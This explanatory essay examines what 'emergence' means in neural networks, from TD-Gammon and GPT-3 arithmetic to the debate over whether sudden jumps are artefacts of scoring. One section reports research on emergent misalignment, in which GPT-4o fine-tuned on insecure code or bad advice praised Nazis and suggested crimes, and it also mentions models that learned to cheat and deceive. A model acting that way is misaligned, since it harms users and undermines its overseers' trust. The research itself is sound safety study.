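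The screening-off test is more direct. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. If the network summarises the game as a board, it should make the same predictions after each order, because the history no longer matters. Keyon Vafa and colleagues used a test of this kind in 2024. A model trained on randomly generated games passed almost perfectly, but a model trained on championship games did badly, even though nearly all its moves were legal. The evidence for an emergent board in Krakauer and colleagues' sense is therefore good for the first model and poor for the second, a difference that their rates of legal moves would not have revealed. The emergence of the board also did not depend on scale, since nobody had to enlarge a model past a threshold to obtain it.

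### When every learned ability is emergent

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a much broader usage of "emergent". The developers of a neural network design its structure and its training algorithm, but nobody programs in the fact that apples grow on trees or that "bring" needs an object. Training produces the network's abilities, and people find out afterwards what they are. On this usage, every ability of a trained network is emergent, whereas most of a car's abilities aren't, because engineers designed the parts to produce them. CSET distinguishes this from the newer usage, in which an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. It sets strong emergence aside as irrelevant to deep learning.

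The broad usage fairly describes how developers make these systems, and it explains why they have to test a finished model to learn what it can do. But it applies equally to an ability that improved steadily and one that appeared suddenly, so calling an ability emergent in this sense gives no information about how it arose. Krakauer and colleagues' usage does give that information, but it requires researchers to look inside the network, which they can rarely do thoroughly for a large model.

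CSET is mainly concerned about dangerous abilities that arrive without warning, such as finding and exploiting critical software flaws. Neither usage of "emergence" identifies such cases. A model might exploit software flaws using thousands of memorised tricks, with no compact internal theory of how programs fail. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence, but it would be just as dangerous, and the model's developers might have had just as little warning.

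## Abilities that training produced without being specified

CSET uses "emergent" broadly enough to include a spam filter's ability to recognise spam, because nobody wrote the rules the filter uses. But the filter's developers did train it to recognise spam, using messages labelled as spam or not spam. It is more puzzling when a program trained only to predict text turns out to translate French. Translation is then an unspecified ability, one that the designers neither programmed nor made an explicit target of training.

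*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones, so an unspecified ability isn't necessarily emergent in that sense. It also need not surprise developers, who may have hoped for it without training for it. A group of programs can have such an ability too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found unplanned cooperation among OpenAI agents running separately in July 2026.

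### TD-Gammon and the opening move

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track, and a player who lands on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start. The network estimates the expected result from any position. The program uses it to score every position it could legally reach, then picks the move that leads to the best one.

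After each move, training changed the weights w by

α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (the sum of λ^(t−k)·∇Yₖ for k from 1 to t)

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α is a small constant, and ∇Yₖ lists how the estimate at move k would change with each weight. If the estimated chance that White wins rises from 0.50 to 0.56, the rule adjusts the weights so that the earlier position would score a little higher. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0.5, the position three moves earlier counts an eighth as much as the latest one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

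Tesauro's backgammon network started with random weights, and its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people, so there was reason to expect little from it. Tesauro called it a "rather surprising finding" that the network learned a good deal with only the positions of the checkers as input. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games.

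The network first learned linear rules, which gave each feature of the board a fixed value. A lone checker, for instance, counted as bad wherever the other checkers stood. These rules were enough to make it better than a typical human beginner. It learned judgements that depend on context later. For example, holding the 7 point, just outside a player's home area, helps to block the opponent early in the game but becomes a liability once the player's other checkers are home. A sum of fixed values can't express that, for the same reason that an affine rule can't compute XOR.

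TD-Gammon was trained to play backgammon well, but its training did not specify how. For about 30 years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always moved one checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a risky play called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published this finding in 1992, and a few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

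The analysis was a rollout, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon played both sides, so a flaw in how it evaluated positions could have affected both the recommendation and the check. Tesauro replied that rollouts had proved reliable in most ordinary positions, even with much weaker programs. The matches against people are more independent evidence. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, and version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. These versions also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, so the program did not overturn opening theory without the help of human knowledge.

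Backgammon itself may be part of the explanation. Tesauro pointed out that the dice force a program playing against itself to explore varied positions and help bring even random games to an end. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair later replaced Tesauro's learning rule and backpropagation with simple hill-climbing. They started with every weight at zero, had networks compete against each other, and also produced a competitive player.

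### One unit that tracked sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read the text one character at a time and kept a running summary of it in 4,096 units. The training target did not include whether a review was favourable.

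The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the 4,096 values to test whether they could separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. The fitting method pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units. One unit held nearly all the information. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all the units together.

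To check that the network was using this unit, the researchers fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. With the value at 1, the network produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, with a few positive sentences. Later experiments on OthelloGPT similarly altered the model's internal representation of the board.

OpenAI said its researchers were "very surprised" that a model trained to predict characters had learned the concept of sentiment. But they had chosen product reviews as training data because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, so only part of the result was unexpected. Tracking sentiment also plausibly improves the predictions, because an angry reviewer and a happy one write different things next. This doesn't explain why a single unit tracks it, which Radford and colleagues left as an open question. Gurnee, Nanda and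 colleagues (2023) later searched larger language models and found individual neurons that were highly relevant to particular features, so the sentiment unit was not an isolated case.

The ability did not extend to all kinds of sentiment. Training the classifier on 10,000 times as many labelled Yelp reviews of local businesses raised its accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suspected that the network, which had been trained on product reviews, had not learned to represent things like hospitality and atmosphere.

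### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 showed abilities in many tasks that its training had not specified. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained this 1.5-billion-parameter transformer to predict the next token in about 8 million documents, gathered from links that Reddit users had rated well. They then tested it on other tasks without further training, using prompts whose natural continuation was the completed task. They prompted it to summarise a news article by adding "TL;DR:" after the text, and to translate a sentence by placing it after a list of sentences paired with their translations.

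| Task | GPT-2's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 55 | 89 for people |
| News summaries | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| French to English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that also search documents |

The first three scores measure overlap with reference answers, on scales up to 100. GPT-2's summaries were barely better than random extracts, but removing "TL;DR:" from the prompt lowered their score by 6.4 points, so the prompt did change the model's behaviour. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. Performance generally rose steadily with model size.

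Radford and colleagues had speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because this would help it predict the text, so they had hoped for the general result. But the model's ability to translate surprised them, because they had deliberately removed web pages in other languages. When they searched the remaining text, they found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 1/500 of what earlier systems of this kind had used. Some of it was in English pages that quoted a French sentence and then explained it.

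In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how examples in a prompt affect the answers of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. A typical test prompt contained 10 to 100 solved examples followed by an unsolved one. The parameters stay fixed during such a test, so the examples can affect the answer only as input. Using examples in this way is called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more.

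In-context learning was not an explicit training target, but OpenAI had reason to expect it. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test the hypothesis that in-context learning would grow stronger with scale. Scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic scores rose much more abruptly.

### Whether the task was already in the training text

A model may seem to have a new ability when it has only seen the test answers during training. Radford and colleagues checked GPT-2 for this and found that, on average, 3.2% of the eight-word runs in common test sets also appeared in the training text. In a test that asks for the last word of a passage, leaving out every example with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

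A bug left some known overlaps with the benchmarks in GPT-3's training text. Retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues rescored the model on "clean" subsets, which usually left out any example that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. They flagged more than half the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. In three reading tests they flagged over 90%, but in every case they inspected, the training text contained the passage without the questions and answers. The training text did include 132 puzzles from the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and the score was 2.6% lower on the clean subset.

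The clean examples might be easier, which would hide a benefit from memorised answers. Brown and colleagues thought it unlikely that a difference in difficulty would cancel the benefit so closely on so many benchmarks, and small models, which can memorise less, showed similar shifts.

These checks test for memorised answers, but they can't show that a task is new to the model, because the training text may demonstrate the same task with different examples. Brown and colleagues described a range of possibilities, from recognising a familiar task to learning a new one from the prompt. Translation must come mostly from training, since a few example sentences can't supply the vocabulary of French. But when a prompt defined the invented verb "to screeg", GPT-3 wrote a sentence containing "screeghed at each other". It combined the meaning given in the prompt with knowledge of how English verbs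 form the past tense, which it must have learned from its training text.

### Whether it is all in-context learning

In 2024 Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that many supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. Researchers had usually tested for these abilities with examples in the prompt, or in models with instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Either could produce the ability that the test was meant to detect. Lu's group ran more than 1,000 experiments on models with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters, and found no evidence that reasoning had emerged in the tests that used neither examples nor instruction tuning.

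This control is useful because it separates what a model does unaided from what it does with help in the prompt. Lu's group also proposed that instruction-tuned models use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples. This is harder to establish, because instruction tuning might use the same mechanism, or it might teach the model something else that produces similar scores.

The argument also leaves in-context learning itself unexplained. Nobody programmed it, although researchers have since traced part of it to attention components called induction heads. If Lu's group is right, what seemed to be dozens of separate unspecified abilities depend on this one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues that supports this dependence in at least one setting. When they abruptly switched a model's training to a new language,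 the model lost almost all of its in-context learning ability within 2,000 steps. Abilities in the new language then failed to appear, even though the model was learning the language itself.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In the most discussed recent case, from early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, here to make such answers more probable. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. It isn't emergent as Wei and colleagues define the term, because Betley's group compared a model before and after fine-tuning, not a small model with a large one.

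Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code* reports that about 20% of the model's answers to non-coding questions were troubling. This figure doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that might bring out such answers, including what the model would do as ruler of the world.

Two controls helped narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the prompts presented the code as educational, so the flaws alone were not enough. The effect apparently depended on the assistant giving the user bad code without a good reason.

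According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley's group found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they tried to measure how surprising it was by giving researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real results mixed in, and asking how expected each one was. Boing Boing (2025) quotes their summary, which says researchers found the real results "highly surprising", particularly the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Mixing in other plausible results was a good precaution, because people who know an outcome tend to think they would have foreseen it. But the survey measured only one group's expectations at one time, so it could not show that nobody could have predicted the effect.

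### Bad advice has the same effect

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

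Misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect can't come only from undoing such training. It appeared with reinforcement learning too, where the model generates its own answers and a grader scores each one with a number. The wrong answers used in fine-tuning had been written by a language model, and their wording might have passed a hostile tone to the new model. That is less likely with reinforcement learning, because a single number carries far less information than a written answer.

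Fine-tuning on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly misaligned.

### How narrow training can have a broad effect

A model uses the same parameters for every question, which partly explains why training on one kind of question can change its answers to another. Suppose the score for a harmful answer is c + a on coding questions and c + b on personal ones, and the sigmoid function turns each score into a probability. Both scores start at −5, a probability of 0.7%. A developer then trains the model on harmful code alone until the coding score reaches 1, a probability of 73%. Because c and a affect the coding score equally, gradient descent raises each by 3. The score on personal questions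 therefore rises to −2, and the probability of a harmful answer to them rises from 0.7% to 12%, although the training data contained no personal questions.

Keeping the effect narrow would require a larger change. To reach the same coding score without moving c, training would have to raise a by 6, whereas raising both a and c by 3 is a move of √18, or about 4.2. This agrees with an argument by Soligo and colleagues, reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

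In this example c is just a number, and a real model must have something that plays the same role. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions, chosen here from 2.1 million. They compared each direction's activity before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added multiples of these directions to the internal vectors of the original GPT-4o to see which made it misaligned. They selected ten and called the strongest the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some models that wrote out their reasoning referred to a "bad boy persona" before answering.

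In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such directions come from. In four models with public parameters, strengthening single directions produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The hostile behaviour thus had a source in the original training text, much as GPT-2's French did, and fine-tuning made it more likely to appear.

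Wang and colleagues suggest that the result seems surprising because people describe the training ("writing insecure code") and the effect ("being evil") with different concepts. If the model represents both partly with the same direction, the result is less surprising, and a developer may be able to predict it. In some of their tests, the toxic-persona direction became more active before the model's answers showed any misalignment.

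### How large and how lasting the effect is

Later experiments have confirmed the effect, but its reported size varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its training field eight times, and the misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

*Position* (2026) reports much lower rates from two training datasets with no malicious content, one about aesthetic preferences and the other about scatological ones. Each fine-tuned model gave 1,200 answers, and a language model judged whether they were coherent and aligned. Among the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.88%) and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) were judged misaligned. *Position* compares these rates with the 4.01% from another group's experiment with deliberately misaligned code. If the comparison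 is fair, the effect does not require malicious examples. But harmless data does not always produce it, since Betley's group saw no effect with secure code. Training on odd preferences may shift a model further from its usual manner than training on ordinary code does.

It is also unclear how easily training can undo the change. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 examples of secure code fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar, almost immediate recovery that was largely an artefact of the lengths of the training answers. After the experimenters evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. This doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which came from different data, but it shows that a fast recovery can have a trivial cause.

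Comparing misalignment rates across experiments is risky. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, includes a separate capability test, and compares each model with a control fine-tuned on harmless data. Models with similar overall rates sometimes differed greatly in which behaviours had changed, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour.

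## Sudden jumps with scale, and whether the metric creates them

The way researchers score answers affects how many of a fine-tuned model's answers count as hostile, and also how suddenly an ability seems to appear as models grow. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University replied that the jumps came from how people had scored the tests.

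### Abilities that appeared at a threshold

For tasks demonstrated in the prompt with a few solved examples, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if performance is random up to some scale and well above random beyond it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their main examples come from published results for five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table shows some of the thresholds they list.

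| Task | Family | Parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
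| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully, using questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. In Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The Word in Context benchmark is an example of a failed forecast. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's design might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

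Methods of prompting and training can have thresholds too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only at about 100 billion parameters. Instruction tuning worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it at about 100 billion. However, another group soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

Wei and colleagues did not think an ability appears at a fixed scale. Chinchilla did well on MMLU, as Gopher did, with a quarter of the parameters and about as much compute. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score rose at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. Thresholds have since fallen. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got 98.5% to 100% of simple additions right, with no special training in arithmetic.

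### Three-digit addition

Brown and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on 2,000 additions of two numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999, and scored the answers by exact match. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% right, and the next largest, with 13 billion, got less than 10%. Krakauer and colleagues report 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1% for one with about 6 billion.

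The largest model had not simply memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the 2,000 problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes also looked like failed attempts at arithmetic, such as not carrying a 1.

It is less clear how sudden the improvement was, because the family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The score could have jumped at 50 billion or risen steadily over the whole range. Wei and colleagues' table puts the threshold at 13 billion, where the model still got more than nine in ten problems wrong. Someone who counts an ability as present only when a model is usually right would put the threshold higher.

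### A measure of breakthroughs

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks. Its developers measured how suddenly scores on each task rose as models got larger, and called this "breakthroughness". According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech and identifying chemical elements.

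For a series of models in order of size, the measure is

(highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median of the squared changes from each model to the next)

with a minus sign if the highest score comes before the lowest. Suppose five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Every change is 20, so the result is 80/20, or 4. If they score 0, 0, 1, 8 and 80 instead, the squared changes are 0, 1, 49 and 5,184. Their median is 25, and the result is 80/5, or 16.

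A high value doesn't always mean an important jump. Scores of 25, 25.1, 25, 25.1 and 27 give a value of 20, because the formula divides a rise of two points by a typical change of 0.1. On a test with four options, these scores could come from models that are all more or less guessing. Researchers therefore need to look at the curves as well.

### The argument that jumps are a mirage

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation for these jumps. Their argument runs as follows:

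1. As models in a family grow, the probability they give to each correct token rises smoothly.
2. Researchers often score answers with rules that turn this probability into a score nonlinearly, or that apply a cut-off.
3. Researchers also use too few test questions to detect low success rates, and test too few large models to show the shape of the curve.
4. Smooth improvement can therefore look sudden and unpredictable.

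The first premise relies on scaling laws. If the loss on a token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c a positive constant and α a negative one, then the probability of the correct token is exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

A scaling law describes the average loss over all tokens, which can fall smoothly even if the loss on one task drops suddenly. If one token in 10,000 belongs to an arithmetic problem, a sudden fall of 2 in the loss on those tokens lowers the average by only 0.0002. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may appear abruptly, and they mention two theories that could explain why. In one, the scaling law itself has breaks. In the other, text contains many separate subtasks, and a larger network can learn more of them.

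The premise therefore has to be tested task by task. Wei and colleagues had already done this for six BIG-bench tasks that seemed to show jumps. The loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were close to chance, so on those tasks, at least, the models were improving before their scores rose.

### From tokens to whole answers

Suppose an answer has L tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting the first two right is p × p, and the probability of getting all L right is

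p × p × … × p = pᴸ

This is the expected score under exact match. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability that each token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but exact match rises by only 11 points. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the model makes about two fewer mistakes and exact match rises by 80 points.

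The effect of scale follows from the same formula. Since p is exp(−loss), exact match is exp(−L × loss), so halving the loss replaces the score with its square root. If a ten-token answer starts with p = 0.5, successive halvings of the loss raise exact match from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. The curve is smooth, but it looks like a jump if the smallest models appear to score zero and there are few models in the middle.

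The formula can also be applied roughly to GPT-3's additions. If each answer had three independent digits, exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. From 6 to 13 billion parameters, about one doubling, the digit score rises by about 22 points. From 13 to 175 billion, almost four doublings, it rises by 50 points, or about 13 per doubling. Exact match rises faster per doubling over the second interval, but the digit score rises more slowly and shows no sign of a sudden improvement between the two largest models.

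The formula is only an approximation, because a token can contain several digits and errors in different digits aren't independent. Forgetting to carry a 1, for example, can make more than one digit wrong. In an extreme case, a model might get half the problems completely right and every digit wrong in the rest. Its p would be 0.5, but its exact-match score on ten-token answers would be 50%, compared with 0.1% from the formula. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent, so they needed to check the formula against real answers.

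### GPT-3's answers scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, and the researchers scored the same answers in two ways. Exact match gave the familiar jump when the right answer had four or five digits. The models improved gradually with size when scored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer.

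Four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The researchers also found that as answers grew from one digit to five, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict. This is better evidence, because the exact-match pattern might not have appeared if errors had been strongly correlated.

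Edit distance may not measure the ability that people care about. Someone who gets nine of the ten digits in a phone number right still reaches the wrong person. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a smoother metric can't explain a sudden rise in exact match, which is the score they want to understand. This is a fair objection to replacing one metric with another and declaring the jump gone. It is weaker against the formula pᴸ, which gives the expected rise in exact match for a given improvement in per-token accuracy.

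Wei and colleagues had anticipated the argument about exact match and thought it incomplete. In their view, it explains how small improvements in the steps of a calculation can produce a large improvement in the final answer, but not why the steps become better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model.

### Multiple-choice questions

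The answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, so L is 1 and exact match can't exaggerate the improvement by multiplying probabilities. Wei and colleagues therefore thought that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring uses a cut-off. A model gets 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If the correct option has a probability of 0.24 and the most probable wrong option has 0.26, swapping those two numbers changes the grade from 0 to 1.

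When each question is scored with a cut-off, the average over thousands of questions jumps only if many of them cross the cut-off at about the same scale. If they cross at different scales, the average rises gradually. The scoring rule alone doesn't explain why many questions would cross at about the same scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked which of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics were associated with jumps. At most five showed possible jumps by the measure of breakthroughs. Exact match and multiple-choice grading together accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-bench jumps in a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand.

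The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used these two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics did not cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-bench often scored the same task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under the other metrics.

They also suggest that some jumps may be chance results. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (they put the number at about a million), and a few would probably look sudden by luck. Chance can't explain GPT-3's 80% on three-digit addition, which was measured on 2,000 problems, but it is a reason to distrust a jump of a few points on a small test.

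The more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and there is no cut-off.

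However, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model's Brier score can improve before the model learns any of the answers. On a question with four options, a model that is always certain of a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option a probability of 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is still no better at picking the right answer. Some of LaMDA's gradual improvement might be of this kind.

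### Jumps made on purpose

If a scoring rule can create a jump, choosing a suitable rule should produce one where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with networks that process images.

In one experiment, networks compressed and then reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when a photograph counted as reconstructed only if its squared error was below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. In another experiment, transformers classified handwritten characters. As the models grew, their accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but their score jumped if they got credit only for classifying a whole group correctly.

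If its errors were independent, a network that recognises 80% of digits would get all ten in a group right about 11% of the time, and one that recognises 98% would do so about 82% of the time. These experiments show that scoring rules alone can produce a jump, but not that they caused any particular jump in a language model, since a sudden change in the model could produce the same curve.

### Tests too small to detect success

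A test with too few questions can hide an ability even if the scoring rule is suitable. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, the probability that it fails all of 100 questions, and so appears on a graph with a score of zero, is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 1,000 questions, the probability of seeing no success is still 37%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 3,000 questions.

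Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by generating more arithmetic problems for GPT-3. Even under exact match, models of every size then did better than chance. This suggests that part of the apparent jump came from low success rates being rounded down to zero on small tests. But test size can't explain the whole gap between 8% and 80% in three-digit addition. With 2,000 problems, a score of 8% has a standard error of only about 0.6 points.

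Hu and colleagues improved the resolution without adding questions. Their method, PassUntil, asks a model the same question repeatedly, with random sampling, until it has answered correctly r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, two correct answers in 5,000 attempts give 0.04%. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after a fixed maximum, such as 100,000 attempts. When they tried repeated sampling on four small public models, the models could solve most questions that had seemed too hard, given enough attempts.

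Hu and colleagues then trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. On one task, guessing the title of a film from emoji, researchers had previously reported a sudden jump. With PassUntil, the small models had low but measurable success rates, which rose steadily with size. (Hu and colleagues left out films with common words as titles, such as *It*, because a model could name them by accident.)

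They also derived a formula for how the success rate should rise:

success rate ≈ exp(−c·N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants fitted to the data. This formula follows from the one for pᴸ if the loss on every token of the answer falls as the same power of N. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line. Before training the 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues used the smaller models to predict how well it would do on programming problems, and they report an error of 0.05%. The smaller models included one with 1.5 billion parameters, so this was a short extrapolation.

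On some tasks, success rose smoothly but faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". Needing several correct steps can't explain this if the loss on each step falls as a power of N. The slowest-falling loss eventually dominates the sum of such losses, so the total falls more and more slowly on a log-log graph, whereas accelerated emergence requires it to fall faster and faster. Hu and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms inside the network may compete to produce the answer.

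PassUntil works only if random guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out ordinary multiple-choice questions. It also makes the meaning of "ability" less clear. A model that writes a correct program once in 100,000 attempts could be useful to someone who can test programs automatically, but useless to someone who has to check each attempt by hand. Whether the ability is present, in Wei and colleagues' terms, might therefore depend on how the user checks the attempts.

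### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues (2024) found performance thresholds that remained when they used continuous metrics. They compared models by training loss because size can be misleading. The 13-billion-parameter Llama, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

In one study, researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens for each. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of the model and tested it on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on nearly the same curves, so a small model and a large one with the same loss did about equally well.

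On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four are MMLU and the Chinese benchmark C-Eval, which both consist of exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which consist of grade-school mathematics problems. Another 28 models, each with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training, stayed close to guessing on all four.

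To test whether the scoring had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two metrics that have no cut-off. The probability given to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only as far as 0.75, the score for spreading probability evenly over four options. It improved beyond that at about the loss where accuracy began to rise. A cut-off in the scoring therefore can't explain these results.

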